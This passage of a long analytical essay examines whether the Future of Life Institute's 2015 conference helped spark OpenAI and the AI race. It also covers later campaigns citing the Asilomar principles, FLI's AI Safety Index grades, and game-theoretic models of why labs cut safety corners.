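A few weeks after the party, Musk and Altman had dinner with several researchers at a hotel in Silicon Valley. The guests at this stage of the planning included Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. FLI's network overlapped with this group. Sutskever had spoken at an FLI dinner in San Francisco on 29 June, and Christiano held one of its 2015 grants. FLI may have helped some of them get to know each other, though Altman was well connected and could probably have found them without it.

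In November Brockman sent Musk a draft announcement. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and make the conversation about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

The competition for staff began before the public had heard of OpenAI. On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had recruited. OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the next day. In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that unless they hired the best people in the world, "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

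This correspondence is strong evidence for the second premise. Musk and Altman started a rival lab because they believed AGI might come soon and did not want Google to control it. In April 2016, Musk answered a request for comment from The New York Times through an aide, saying that OpenAI was created to keep AI's power out of the hands of "any one company or person."

The emails are more reliable than later recollections, because the people writing them did not know they would be read in court. But the public has seen only a selection, released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. OpenAI's December 2024 timeline begins in November 2015, with Musk questioning the nonprofit structure, so it omits Altman's proposal from that May. Musk had his own reasons to present OpenAI as a betrayed charity. He had started a competing for-profit company in 2023, as Legum (2026) points out in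 *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*.

### DeepMind's meeting at SpaceX

Critics often confuse the Puerto Rico conference with a private meeting at SpaceX on 14 August 2015. DeepMind, not FLI, arranged the SpaceX meeting, which was the first session of the ethics board that DeepMind's founders had demanded when they sold their company to Google.

Hassabis wanted the world's best AI researchers to work together on one project, so that nobody would need to race. According to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, he let Musk host the meeting partly to win over potential rivals. Musk and Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there, and four months later both were among OpenAI's funders. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry and felt double-crossed by his guests.

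Mallaby's version is probably close to how Hassabis saw it. Hassabis may well have been treated badly, since Musk had agreed to Altman's plan seven weeks before hearing DeepMind's. That also means Musk could not have gotten the idea at the meeting. What he heard there might have alarmed him or helped him plan, but no public record of the discussion shows which.

The SpaceX meeting is a better example than Puerto Rico of a safety meeting that may have backfired. A lab that tries to reassure outsiders by showing them its plans may also reveal how far behind they are. FLI's Puerto Rico conference carried much less of this risk, because most of the eighty or so participants were discussing research questions and no lab was asking the others to accept its lead.

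### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky made the harshest version of the accusation, writing on Twitter in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and ended a "nascent spirit of cooperation". In his view, nothing else the people involved had done in their lives mattered by comparison.

In a 2023 podcast interview, he linked OpenAI's launch to a conference on the risk of AI disaster that Musk had attended, almost certainly the one in Puerto Rico. He recalled hoping that powerful people were finally taking notice. "And what came out of that conference, well, was OpenAI," he said, calling it "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything".

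Like Max Tegmark, Yudkowsky reasons that nobody knows how to make a very powerful AI safe, so it hardly matters who builds one first. He thinks sharing the technology widely adds to the danger, because any safe system would depend on careful limits that someone else could remove. Musk had once compared AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky complained that Musk's solution was "to put a demon summoning circle in every household".

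Yudkowsky also thought Musk had chosen openness because his friends were calling him a Luddite. The emails do not support this. They show that Musk was preoccupied with Google and DeepMind and that Altman made the proposal.

It is also hard to tell how much cooperation there was for OpenAI to end. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant asked what kind of cooperation OpenAI was supposed to have ended, and another doubted that much would have developed without it. There was some cooperation, since people from Google, DeepMind and Facebook had signed the same letter as Musk, and Hassabis had invited possible competitors to his ethics board. But Hassabis's idea of cooperation was for the others to support a project that belonged to Google, so people who feared control by one company had a good reason to refuse.

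Alexander (2015) also thought that the spirit of cooperation was failing before OpenAI appeared. *Should AI Be Open?*, published six days after the launch, argued against OpenAI's plan to share its research because careless teams could copy a careful team's designs and skip the tests, an argument Bostrom later made as well. People in the field had given Alexander the impression of "a competition that was heating up", and he thought OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation" by people who saw no other way to keep up and do some safety research.

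Somebody sent Musk a link to this essay in January 2016 and warned that his approach might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied with his email about becoming less open over time. OpenAI's founders had heard the main objection within a month of the launch. They responded to the part about publishing but stayed in the race.

### How the safety community received OpenAI

Few people in the safety community objected as strongly as Alexander at the time. FLI posted OpenAI's statement on its website on launch day without criticism. The statement, reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), named Yoshua Bengio as an adviser. Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was friendly too. MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) called the launch "the biggest news" and praised the "top-notch machine learning experts" on the staff. Yudkowsky says he was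 in despair that year, but his institute's announcement gave no sign of it.

FLI also republished Alexander's attack on OpenAI the day it came out, so its members had read the case against the lab. FLI's review of 2015 does not mention OpenAI, even though it lists minor talks, such as one at a screening of *Dr. Strangelove*. If FLI had thought OpenAI came out of its conference, it would probably have claimed credit.

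Tegmark presented OpenAI as a hopeful development in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. That same year, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had helped pay for FLI's 2015 grants, gave OpenAI $30 million. This is stronger evidence that the safety community sped up the race than anything that happened in Puerto Rico, because the money and approval went directly to a company trying to build AGI. Open Philanthropy presumably hoped to make OpenAI more careful.

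### Faster, but less safe?

OpenAI almost certainly made AI development faster. Google had kept its own chatbot from the public until ChatGPT put it under pressure to compete. A few months after ChatGPT's launch, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Mallaby reports that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. If so, rivalry between two labs full of people worried about safety hastened one of the field's most consequential product launches.

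Musk now agrees. *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he told the editor of *The Economist* that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally accelerated the race he hoped to slow. This admission reflects badly on him, which would normally make it more credible, but he had lost a $150 billion case against OpenAI two months earlier (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and criticism of the company also helps his own lab. The history of ChatGPT is better evidence than his opinion.

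Participants in the LessWrong discussion identified other ways OpenAI had added to the pressure. It published its work on GPT models and on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they grow, and so showed other companies what to build. It also became a second leading AGI lab, and getting two labs to slow down together is harder than persuading one.

It is harder to say whether all this made AI less safe. One participant suggested that DeepMind, with its greater resources, might have developed large language models later but pushed them to dangerous levels more quickly, leaving the world less time between seeing what the technology could do and having to control it. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) argues that OpenAI had reduced the overall risk by releasing useful but visibly flawed products, which let the public discuss AI in concrete terms.

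Bengio's case offers some support for this, since ChatGPT led him to change course when FLI's letter and principles had not. But the rush after ChatGPT also led companies to cut their safety testing, and public discussion has not yet removed the incentive to do so. On balance, the rivalry has probably made development less safe so far, but this half of the third premise is much less certain than the claim that OpenAI sped up development.

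### What would have happened anyway

Companies were already competing for AI researchers two years before the Puerto Rico meeting. In autumn 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at Toronto published a paper on a neural network that recognized objects with surprising accuracy. Baidu offered the three of them $12 million to join the company. Hinton did not know how much they were worth, so he held an auction.

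Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for Hinton's team, according to Metz and colleagues. DeepMind soon withdrew. Microsoft dropped out after the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and dropped out again. Hinton's team ended the bidding at $44 million, while the bids were still rising, because they wanted to work for Google. Hassabis concluded that a small company could not compete for talent against such buyers, and decided to sell DeepMind. Google bought it for $650 million, although Facebook had offered the founders more.

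Companies were already competing over AI when Hinton held his auction, before FLI existed. In March 2016, an online audience of 200 million watched DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. That match must have persuaded far more people of AI's potential than any private conference did.

However, the auction does not show that the same race would have followed at the same time. The bidders wanted people who could improve their products, and hardly any of them were trying to build AGI. Google could have kept competing with Baidu and Microsoft over image recognition for years without releasing its chatbots. OpenAI mattered because it pursued general intelligence openly and then sold its work to the public. Some other company would probably have done this eventually, perhaps with founders who cared less about safety, but nobody can say when.

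Any rough estimate of how much the Puerto Rico conference sped up the race depends heavily on guesses. Suppose OpenAI brought the race forward by three years, and the conference raised the chance of somebody founding OpenAI from 80% to 90%. The conference would then have sped up the race, on average, by a tenth of three years, or a little under four months. If the chance without the conference was only 50%, the figure rises to more than fourteen months. Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind and Altman's focus on Google both suggest that the lower estimate is nearer the truth. But no evidence can settle these numbers, so the fourth premise is untestable.

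The meetings also deserve credit for helping safety research. During 2015, FLI's members took the subject to the main machine-learning conferences, to British members of parliament and to an event at the United Nations. After seeing the Puerto Rico letter, a group of economists and business leaders wrote their own open letter about AI's effects on the economy. Young researchers could work on safety with less fear for their careers, and some had grants to do it.

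OpenAI also benefited from this new respectability. A reputation for caution helped the new competitor attract researchers it could not have won with money alone. When DeepMind tried to hire its recruits away, Altman told Musk that they felt great about staying, because DeepMind's offers did not have "do the right thing" on their side.

Defenders of the meetings who argue that the race was coming anyway also have to apply that argument to the meetings' successes. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and research groups in Oxford, Cambridge and California were already working on the risks. Safety research would probably have become respectable without FLI, though perhaps some years later, leaving less time to do it.

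## How later campaigns used the Asilomar principles

The Asilomar principles recorded what people across the AI field could agree on in 2017. Campaigners, most of them at FLI, have since cited the list as proof that experts support an idea and as a standard for judging companies. In 2023, for example, FLI quoted the principles to AI labs and said the labs had failed to meet them. More recently, campaigners have asked for things that would probably never have won 90% support at Asilomar.

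### California and Vermont

In August 2018 both houses of the California legislature adopted ACR 215, a resolution supporting the 23 principles as "guiding values" for AI and related public policy. Its author, Assemblyman Kevin Kiley, openly relied on the prominence of the signatories. GovTech quotes him saying that "the heads of AI at Facebook and Google and Apple are signatories". LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) shows that the secretary of state filed the resolution on 7 September.

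The resolution had no legal effect. Capitol Weekly's *Resolutions used in the California Legislature* explains that a resolution expresses the legislature's opinion and, unlike a bill, does not have the force of law. The Future of Life Institute conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Kiley also said that endorsing them would reinforce California's "competitive edge", an argument that fits poorly with the principle called Race Avoidance.

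The California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB594* (2019) would have gone slightly further by having an eight-member commission write an ethical framework "informed by the 23 Asilomar AI Principles". But the commission's report would have been advisory, so the bill would not have obliged companies to follow any of the principles. It does not appear to have become law.

In 2023 another assemblyman, Josh Hoover, introduced a nearly identical resolution, ACR 96. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) records that the Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August. On 23 August the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, where it died without a vote. That same day the secretary of state filed a different resolution on AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023). It supported President Biden's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a newer text that legislators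 could endorse instead of the Asilomar principles.

Some people who cited the principles had apparently not read them closely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) says that Hoover's resolution does not specifically address the threat to human existence, although principle 21 refers to "catastrophic or existential risks". Hoover praised the list for including fairness, but fairness is not on it. No organization, not even FLI, had registered support for the resolution by the time of the hearing.

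The best argument for citing the principles this way is that it gets busy legislators to look at an unfamiliar subject. Kiley said he had used his resolution "to put some of these issues on people's radar", and it cost the state almost nothing. California eventually regulated the labs with SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. But the law came seven years after the resolution, and the resolution probably had little to do with it.

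FLI's work in Vermont was more practical. Legislators there were considering a 2021 bill to create a state AI commission and asked FLI for specific comments. FLI's reply, *Comments on Draft 1.4* (Brown and Gutierrez, 2022), addressed individual lines of the draft, such as page 5, line 20, on the contents of an inventory of automated decision systems. Such advice is more likely than the 23 Asilomar principles to change what an official does. The bill became law that year and created an AI division within the state government.

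FLI continued to use the principles as a credential. In October 2023, *Written Statement of Dr Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* introduced FLI to American senators partly as the organization that had coordinated the principles. Tegmark told the senators they were acting too slowly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*.

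### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its first paragraph quotes Asilomar principle 20, that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with care and resources that match its importance, and then states that "Unfortunately, this level of planning and management is not happening".

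With that sentence, FLI turned a statement of agreement into an accusation. It cited principle 20, although the letter goes on to describe "an out-of-control race" and principle 5 is the one about racing. FLI would have had to prove a breach of principle 5 lab by lab. Principle 20 covers the whole field, so an outsider can argue that it is not being met without any inside information. That breadth also makes the accusation easy to deny, since a lab can reply that its own planning is careful enough.

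The letter also quotes OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories answered, "We agree. That point is now." This is the stronger of the two quotations because OpenAI had published those words only weeks earlier, whereas no company had endorsed principle 20.

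The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit.

By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, nearly five times as many as the Asilomar principles have today. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Tom Gruber, a co-creator of Apple's Siri, signed both texts. Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing principles, signed the letter, as did three DeepMind researchers. Demis Hassabis had signed the Asilomar principles but did not sign the letter.

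No leading lab paused, and Musk launched xAI in 2023. On 30 May that year, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They had not signed the call for a pause, but they now publicly acknowledged the scale of the danger, much as the signatories of principle 20 had done.

### The AI Safety Index

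FLI has since made its criticism more systematic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), first published in November 2024 and now in its fourth edition, gives AI companies letter grades for safety. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the independence of outside testers.
- Current harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
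- Safety frameworks covers the quality of each company's published rules.
- Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability covers legal structure and the protection of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing covers openness, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts (Russell, Zeng, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Robert Trager) then graded the domains they knew best. Each could choose how to weight the indicators. FLI averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

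| Company | Score out of 4.3 | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

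FLI evidently rounds scores down when it assigns letter grades. A B- starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points and OpenAI missed a C+, its previous grade, by 0.02. One sentence in the full report gives OpenAI a C+, but the tables and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both show a C.

When the previous edition came out, Max Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that companies were chasing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely, which reviewers found "kind of jarring". Seven months later, the best grade for existential safety was still a D+. Reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause. The evidence stops in June, so the grades don't reflect the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made later in 2026.

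The Index does not use the Asilomar wording, and its main text never mentions the principles. FLI says its domains echo the European Union's code of practice and the G7's Hiroshima Process, a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers. The Index covers many of the same subjects as the principles, including safety, privacy, openness and military use. But it has no indicator for sharing AI's wealth, the subject of principle 15, probably because there is so little conduct to measure.

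The best argument for this kind of measurement is that it replaces a vague standard, "commensurate care", with definite ones that anyone can check, such as whether a lab has published a whistleblowing policy. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published one. FLI carried over 35 of the 37 indicators from the previous edition, so readers can see whether a company has retreated since then. The method still depends heavily on what companies disclose. FLI concedes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to take official reports as true.

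It is unclear whether the grades have changed any company's behaviour. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but FLI notes that five companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, and those deadlines are a more likely cause than the grades. xAI answered the earlier surveys but did not answer this one.

### Is FLI grading others against its own text?

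An obvious objection is that FLI organized the Asilomar conference, drafted the principles, and now grades AI labs against them. The usual reply is that leaders of the graded labs signed the text, so FLI is only holding them to principles they endorsed.

That reply works for two of the nine companies. Hassabis signed while running DeepMind, and Musk signed before founding xAI. For OpenAI and Meta, FLI has claimed the support of research leaders without naming them. Five of the nine companies did not exist in 2017. Even Hassabis and Musk agreed only that advanced AI deserved a great deal of care, which does not commit them to FLI's view of how much is enough. FLI can fairly ask them for an explanation because they signed, but their signatures don't show that FLI is right.

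The objection to the Index has to be different, because the graders were not applying the Asilomar text. FLI chose the indicators and the graders, and two of the indicators reward cooperation with FLI. They record whether a company answered the survey and whether it has endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by FLI, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. A company that thinks such a prohibition is a mistake could therefore get a lower grade for disagreeing with FLI.

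These two indicators have little effect on the overall grades. If the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain counted equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of a company's overall score, which is too little to explain why no company scored well above a C+ or why xAI failed. But on the same assumption, the difference between an F and an A+ for endorsing the statement is worth about 0.07 points, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. FLI could drop both indicators with very little loss, and doing so would remove its critics' best example.

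### From conditions to a prohibition

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. This is a much stronger demand than anything agreed at Asilomar. A lab that sincerely meant to benefit everyone could develop superintelligence now and still comply with principle 23, Common Good, but it would breach the proposed prohibition.

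The signatories changed as well. Bengio and Russell signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton joined them, but many other prominent signatories came from outside the field, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. According to the Index, six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind signed, but none of their leaders did. Hassabis, who signed in 2017, signed neither of the later texts, and Musk signed in 2017 and 2023 but not this time. Peng Zhang of Z.ai, a Chinese lab, was the only chief executive among the nine companies to sign. Z.ai got an F for existential safety, and a reviewer described its strategy of waiting for government guidance as "complete passivity".

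No country has adopted the prohibition, but in June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Hassabis had already said that he would support a pause. FLI complains in the Index that these offers would take effect only if companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms. The complaint is a little unfair, because FLI itself had asked in its 2023 letter for a verifiable pause that included all the key developers. The important difference is that FLI also wanted governments to step in if the labs failed to agree.

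FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeats the demand for a prohibition on superintelligence. It also calls for off-switches for powerful systems, legal liability for companies and a ban on systems designed to improve or copy themselves without human control. Asilomar Principle 22 would allow self-improving and self-copying systems under strict controls. Like the 2025 statement, the declaration drew support from both the American left and right. FLI followed it with a Pro-Human Assembly, but no government is known to have taken up the declaration's central demand. FLI's home page now has the slogan "Fighting for a human future", though the page's description for search engines still describes FLI as best known for the Asilomar principles.

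There is a good case for replacing the principles with these demands. Nine years of experience suggest that labs can easily accommodate norms about purposes and care, whereas legislators can enact a prohibition, and violations of it are much easier to recognize. Appealing to voters also makes sense if the labs will not restrain themselves. But the change has lost FLI the signatories who made the 2017 list unusual. Campaigners could at least quote the principles back to Hassabis, because he had signed them.

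### The other Asilomar principles

A second set of principles now uses the Asilomar name. On 8 and 9 April 2026, more than 100 experts met at the Asilomar conference grounds to discuss AI's effects on nuclear and biological weapons. In June, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. They do not mention the 2017 list, and FLI is not among the authors.

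The 2026 principles are worded more firmly than FLI's. All seven headings use "must", and the text states that AI systems "must not initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons". Developers are to assess new capabilities before releasing a model, with more oversight as the risks increase. The procedure may partly explain the firmer wording, because the conference's secretariat adopted the principles after hearing the discussions, whereas in 2017 each principle needed the support of 90% of the participants. Berke and colleagues describe the text as the first statement of an "Asilomar Process", so more may follow. Anyone who cites "the Asilomar principle on human control" now has to specify whether they mean principle 16 from 2017, on delegating decisions to machines, or principle 2 from 2026, on launching nuclear weapons.

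## Why so many signatures bound so little

More than 11,000 people have signed the Puerto Rico letter, and 5,720 have signed the Asilomar principles. Labs whose leaders signed or attended have since shortened safety tests, kept their methods secret and abandoned specific promises. There are five plausible explanations, and each suggests a different remedy:

- The wording was so loose that almost any conduct fitted it, so the drafters should have been more precise.
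- Individuals signed, so FLI should have asked for the signatures of companies and governments.
- Nobody checked what signatories did or punished them, so the texts needed inspectors and penalties.
- Labs gained by cutting corners whatever their leaders had signed, so somebody had to change what they stood to gain.
- The people who mattered later were absent or not yet in the field, so the list of signatories should have been wider.

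People have tried most of these remedies since 2017, and the results give some idea of how much each would have helped.

### Loose wording

Each Asilomar principle needed support from 90% of participants, which favored wording that hardly anyone minded. Blue and Hogan (2024) give examples of the result in their critique, *Getting democracy wrong*. Principle 1 contrasts "beneficial" with "undirected" intelligence, but something undirected can be beneficial and something tightly controlled can do harm. Principle 12 gives people rights over the data they generate but omits the data that others collect about them.

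The White House commitments of 2023 are rough evidence that loose wording was not the main problem, because companies did poorly even on a precise promise. They had promised to reward outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems, which is easy to understand and check. Yet Wang and colleagues gave the 16 companies an average of 34% on this promise, and eight got zero. A company has good reason to advertise such rewards, so a zero probably means that it offered none.

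Vague promises were easier to satisfy. Companies also promised to work on "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for partnering with two child-protection groups, even though the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. They gave credit for any constructive step because the wording offered no better standard.

The labs' own promises also count against this explanation. Anthropic's pledge to pause training and OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute were about as precise as any in the field, but each company dropped its promise. The precision was valuable because it let outsiders see this happen, but it did not prevent it.

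### Signing for oneself

*why i left google deepmind*, an essay by a former employee, shows how little one person's signature can do inside a company. Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. He is among the most senior people at Google, but he could sign only for himself. The former employee persuaded him to co-sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and also asked him to use his influence to stop Google from making its own deal with the military. The former employee doubts that Dean did so. This is only one person's account, and a military contract does not necessarily breach a pledge about autonomous weapons.

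Companies themselves signed the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues gave those companies an average score of 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, though some may have had good security that they did not disclose. The study had no comparison group of companies that had not signed, so the scores cannot show how much signing helped.

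The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten developers. Regular contact between rivals may have helped. But the members were also some of the largest developers, with the most staff to write the public documents that earned points.

When a company signs a set of commitments, outsiders can at least score how well it keeps them. Nobody could draw up a similar table for the Asilomar principles without first deciding which companies they applied to. Company signatures would have made compliance with the principles easier to check, but the average score of 53% suggests that signatures would not have been enough to ensure it.

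### No inspector and no penalty

The White House set up no way to monitor the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues call a key flaw in their design. They suggest that each company publish a report six months after making such promises. The report would list what the company did about each one, so that readers could see whether the promises had changed what it did.

Principles might still work when no one checks compliance, if conscience makes developers who have read a rule hesitate before breaking it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested a similar idea on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a large professional society whose code is meant to guide decisions in computing.

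Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and the other half that it rested on the ACM code, which they showed them in a short version. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 awkward situations, many of them adapted from questions that programmers had asked online. In one, the developer could copy data to a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 41 of the 49 who had seen the code and 47 of the 56 who had not chose to stay late, or 84% of each group.

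The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or for professionals. Knowing about a scandal may have mattered more. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen affair, in which software cheated emissions tests, and none of them was willing to write similar software, while students who did not mention it were more willing. But students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more scrupulous to begin with.

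McNamara and colleagues showed people a code they had neither signed nor helped to write. Both groups in the experiment also heard that their employer valued ethics, which would shrink any difference between them. Several earlier experiments in other fields had found fewer unethical choices when people saw a code, though others had found no effect. The experiment is good evidence that reading a list of principles is not enough by itself, but weaker evidence about people who publicly sign one.

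Labs respond quickly to a body that can stop them from selling. In June 2026 an American export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), OpenAI hoped to avoid the same fate and agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted. The pause letter, with more than 27,000 signatures, had not achieved a halt like the one this order imposed. But the government had no established rules or procedure for issuing such an order, so a careful lab could not have known in advance how to avoid one.

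### The arithmetic of cutting corners

Suppose two labs each decide whether to test a model carefully or to cut corners. The points in the table below measure how well each lab does, counting profit, prestige and safety together. Game theorists call the first pattern a prisoner's dilemma and the second a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

| What the labs do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
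|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 each | 4 each |
| One cuts corners | 4 for the cutter, 0 for the careful lab | 3 for the cutter, 0 for the careful lab |
| Both cut corners | 1 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab with a careful rival gets 4 points by cutting corners and 3 by being careful. If its rival cuts corners, it gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by being careful. Cutting corners gains it one point either way, so both labs do it and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both were careful. Their leaders could sign principle 5 sincerely and still face this temptation.

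In this game, a lab does better by being careful only if the expected penalty for breaking its promise is more than 1. Embarrassment might be part of that penalty, but labs will also consider their chances of getting caught. If outsiders discover only one breach in four, the penalty for a discovered breach has to be more than 4.

Labs release new models every few months, so they play this game repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each lab stays careful until the other cuts a corner, and cuts corners itself from then on. A lab that cheats gains one point now and loses two in every later round, so staying careful is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one in three. But this works only if each lab can see what the other did. It also fails if a lab expects its next model to win the whole race, because that lab doesn't expect another round.

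In the stag hunt, a lab wants to be careful if its rival is. Let p be the chance that the rival is careful. Being careful is worth 4p on average, and cutting corners is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so being careful is better when p is above two-thirds. A signature can help even if breaking the pledge carries no penalty. If it raises a lab's estimate of p from 60% to 70%, the lab should switch from cutting corners to being careful.

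Trust is much harder to achieve among six labs than between two. Suppose a lab has five rivals who decide independently, and one careless rival is enough to leave every careful lab with nothing. If each rival has a probability p of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is p⁵, which is above two in three only if p is above about 92%. A lab that thought each rival was 80% likely to be careful would put that chance at only 33%, and would cut corners.

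The labs' behaviour has features of both games. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it gave its competitors' speed as a reason, and several labs have clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a rival does. But Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next model fits neither game well, because in both games a lab that expects its rivals to press on should press on too. Its leaders may have feared an accident more than these numbers reflect, or thought they would lose little by waiting six weeks.

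Incentives explain more of the record than loose wording does, because they also explain why labs abandoned precise promises. In a stag hunt, where each lab prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, a public promise can still be enough to secure cooperation if the other labs believe it.

### More teams and more information

Some of the people in Puerto Rico already knew about the problem of incentives. Fifteen months before the conference, Nick Bostrom, one of its speakers, and two colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had published *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a mathematical model of how the danger in a race depends on the number of teams and on what the teams know.

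In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than taking risks.

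If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or total safety if that figure is 1 or more. Extra teams and extra enmity therefore both lead to fewer precautions. The formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
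| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because a team will gamble if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and sees a rival close behind. With five teams, the danger is already so high that learning about the others adds only about half a percentage point.

There are two exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters far more than risk-taking, adding teams makes the race safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks. With μ at 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. And when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

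A conference cannot do much about μ, which depends on the technology, but it might reduce enmity. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries, merge their projects or agree on common aims. The Asilomar principles were an attempt to set common aims.

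The dangerous information in the model is about capability, so these results may not count against other kinds of openness. No team in the model can show another how careful it is being, but a good safety audit would make that possible. An auditor who confirmed that a lab had tested its AI system properly, without revealing how advanced the system was, could increase trust without making the race closer.

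### Who was missing

Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei attended Asilomar and went on to lead the labs behind today's strongest public models. Elon Musk spoke there six years before he launched xAI. The principles' weak effect on the leading American labs therefore has very little to do with important people being absent.

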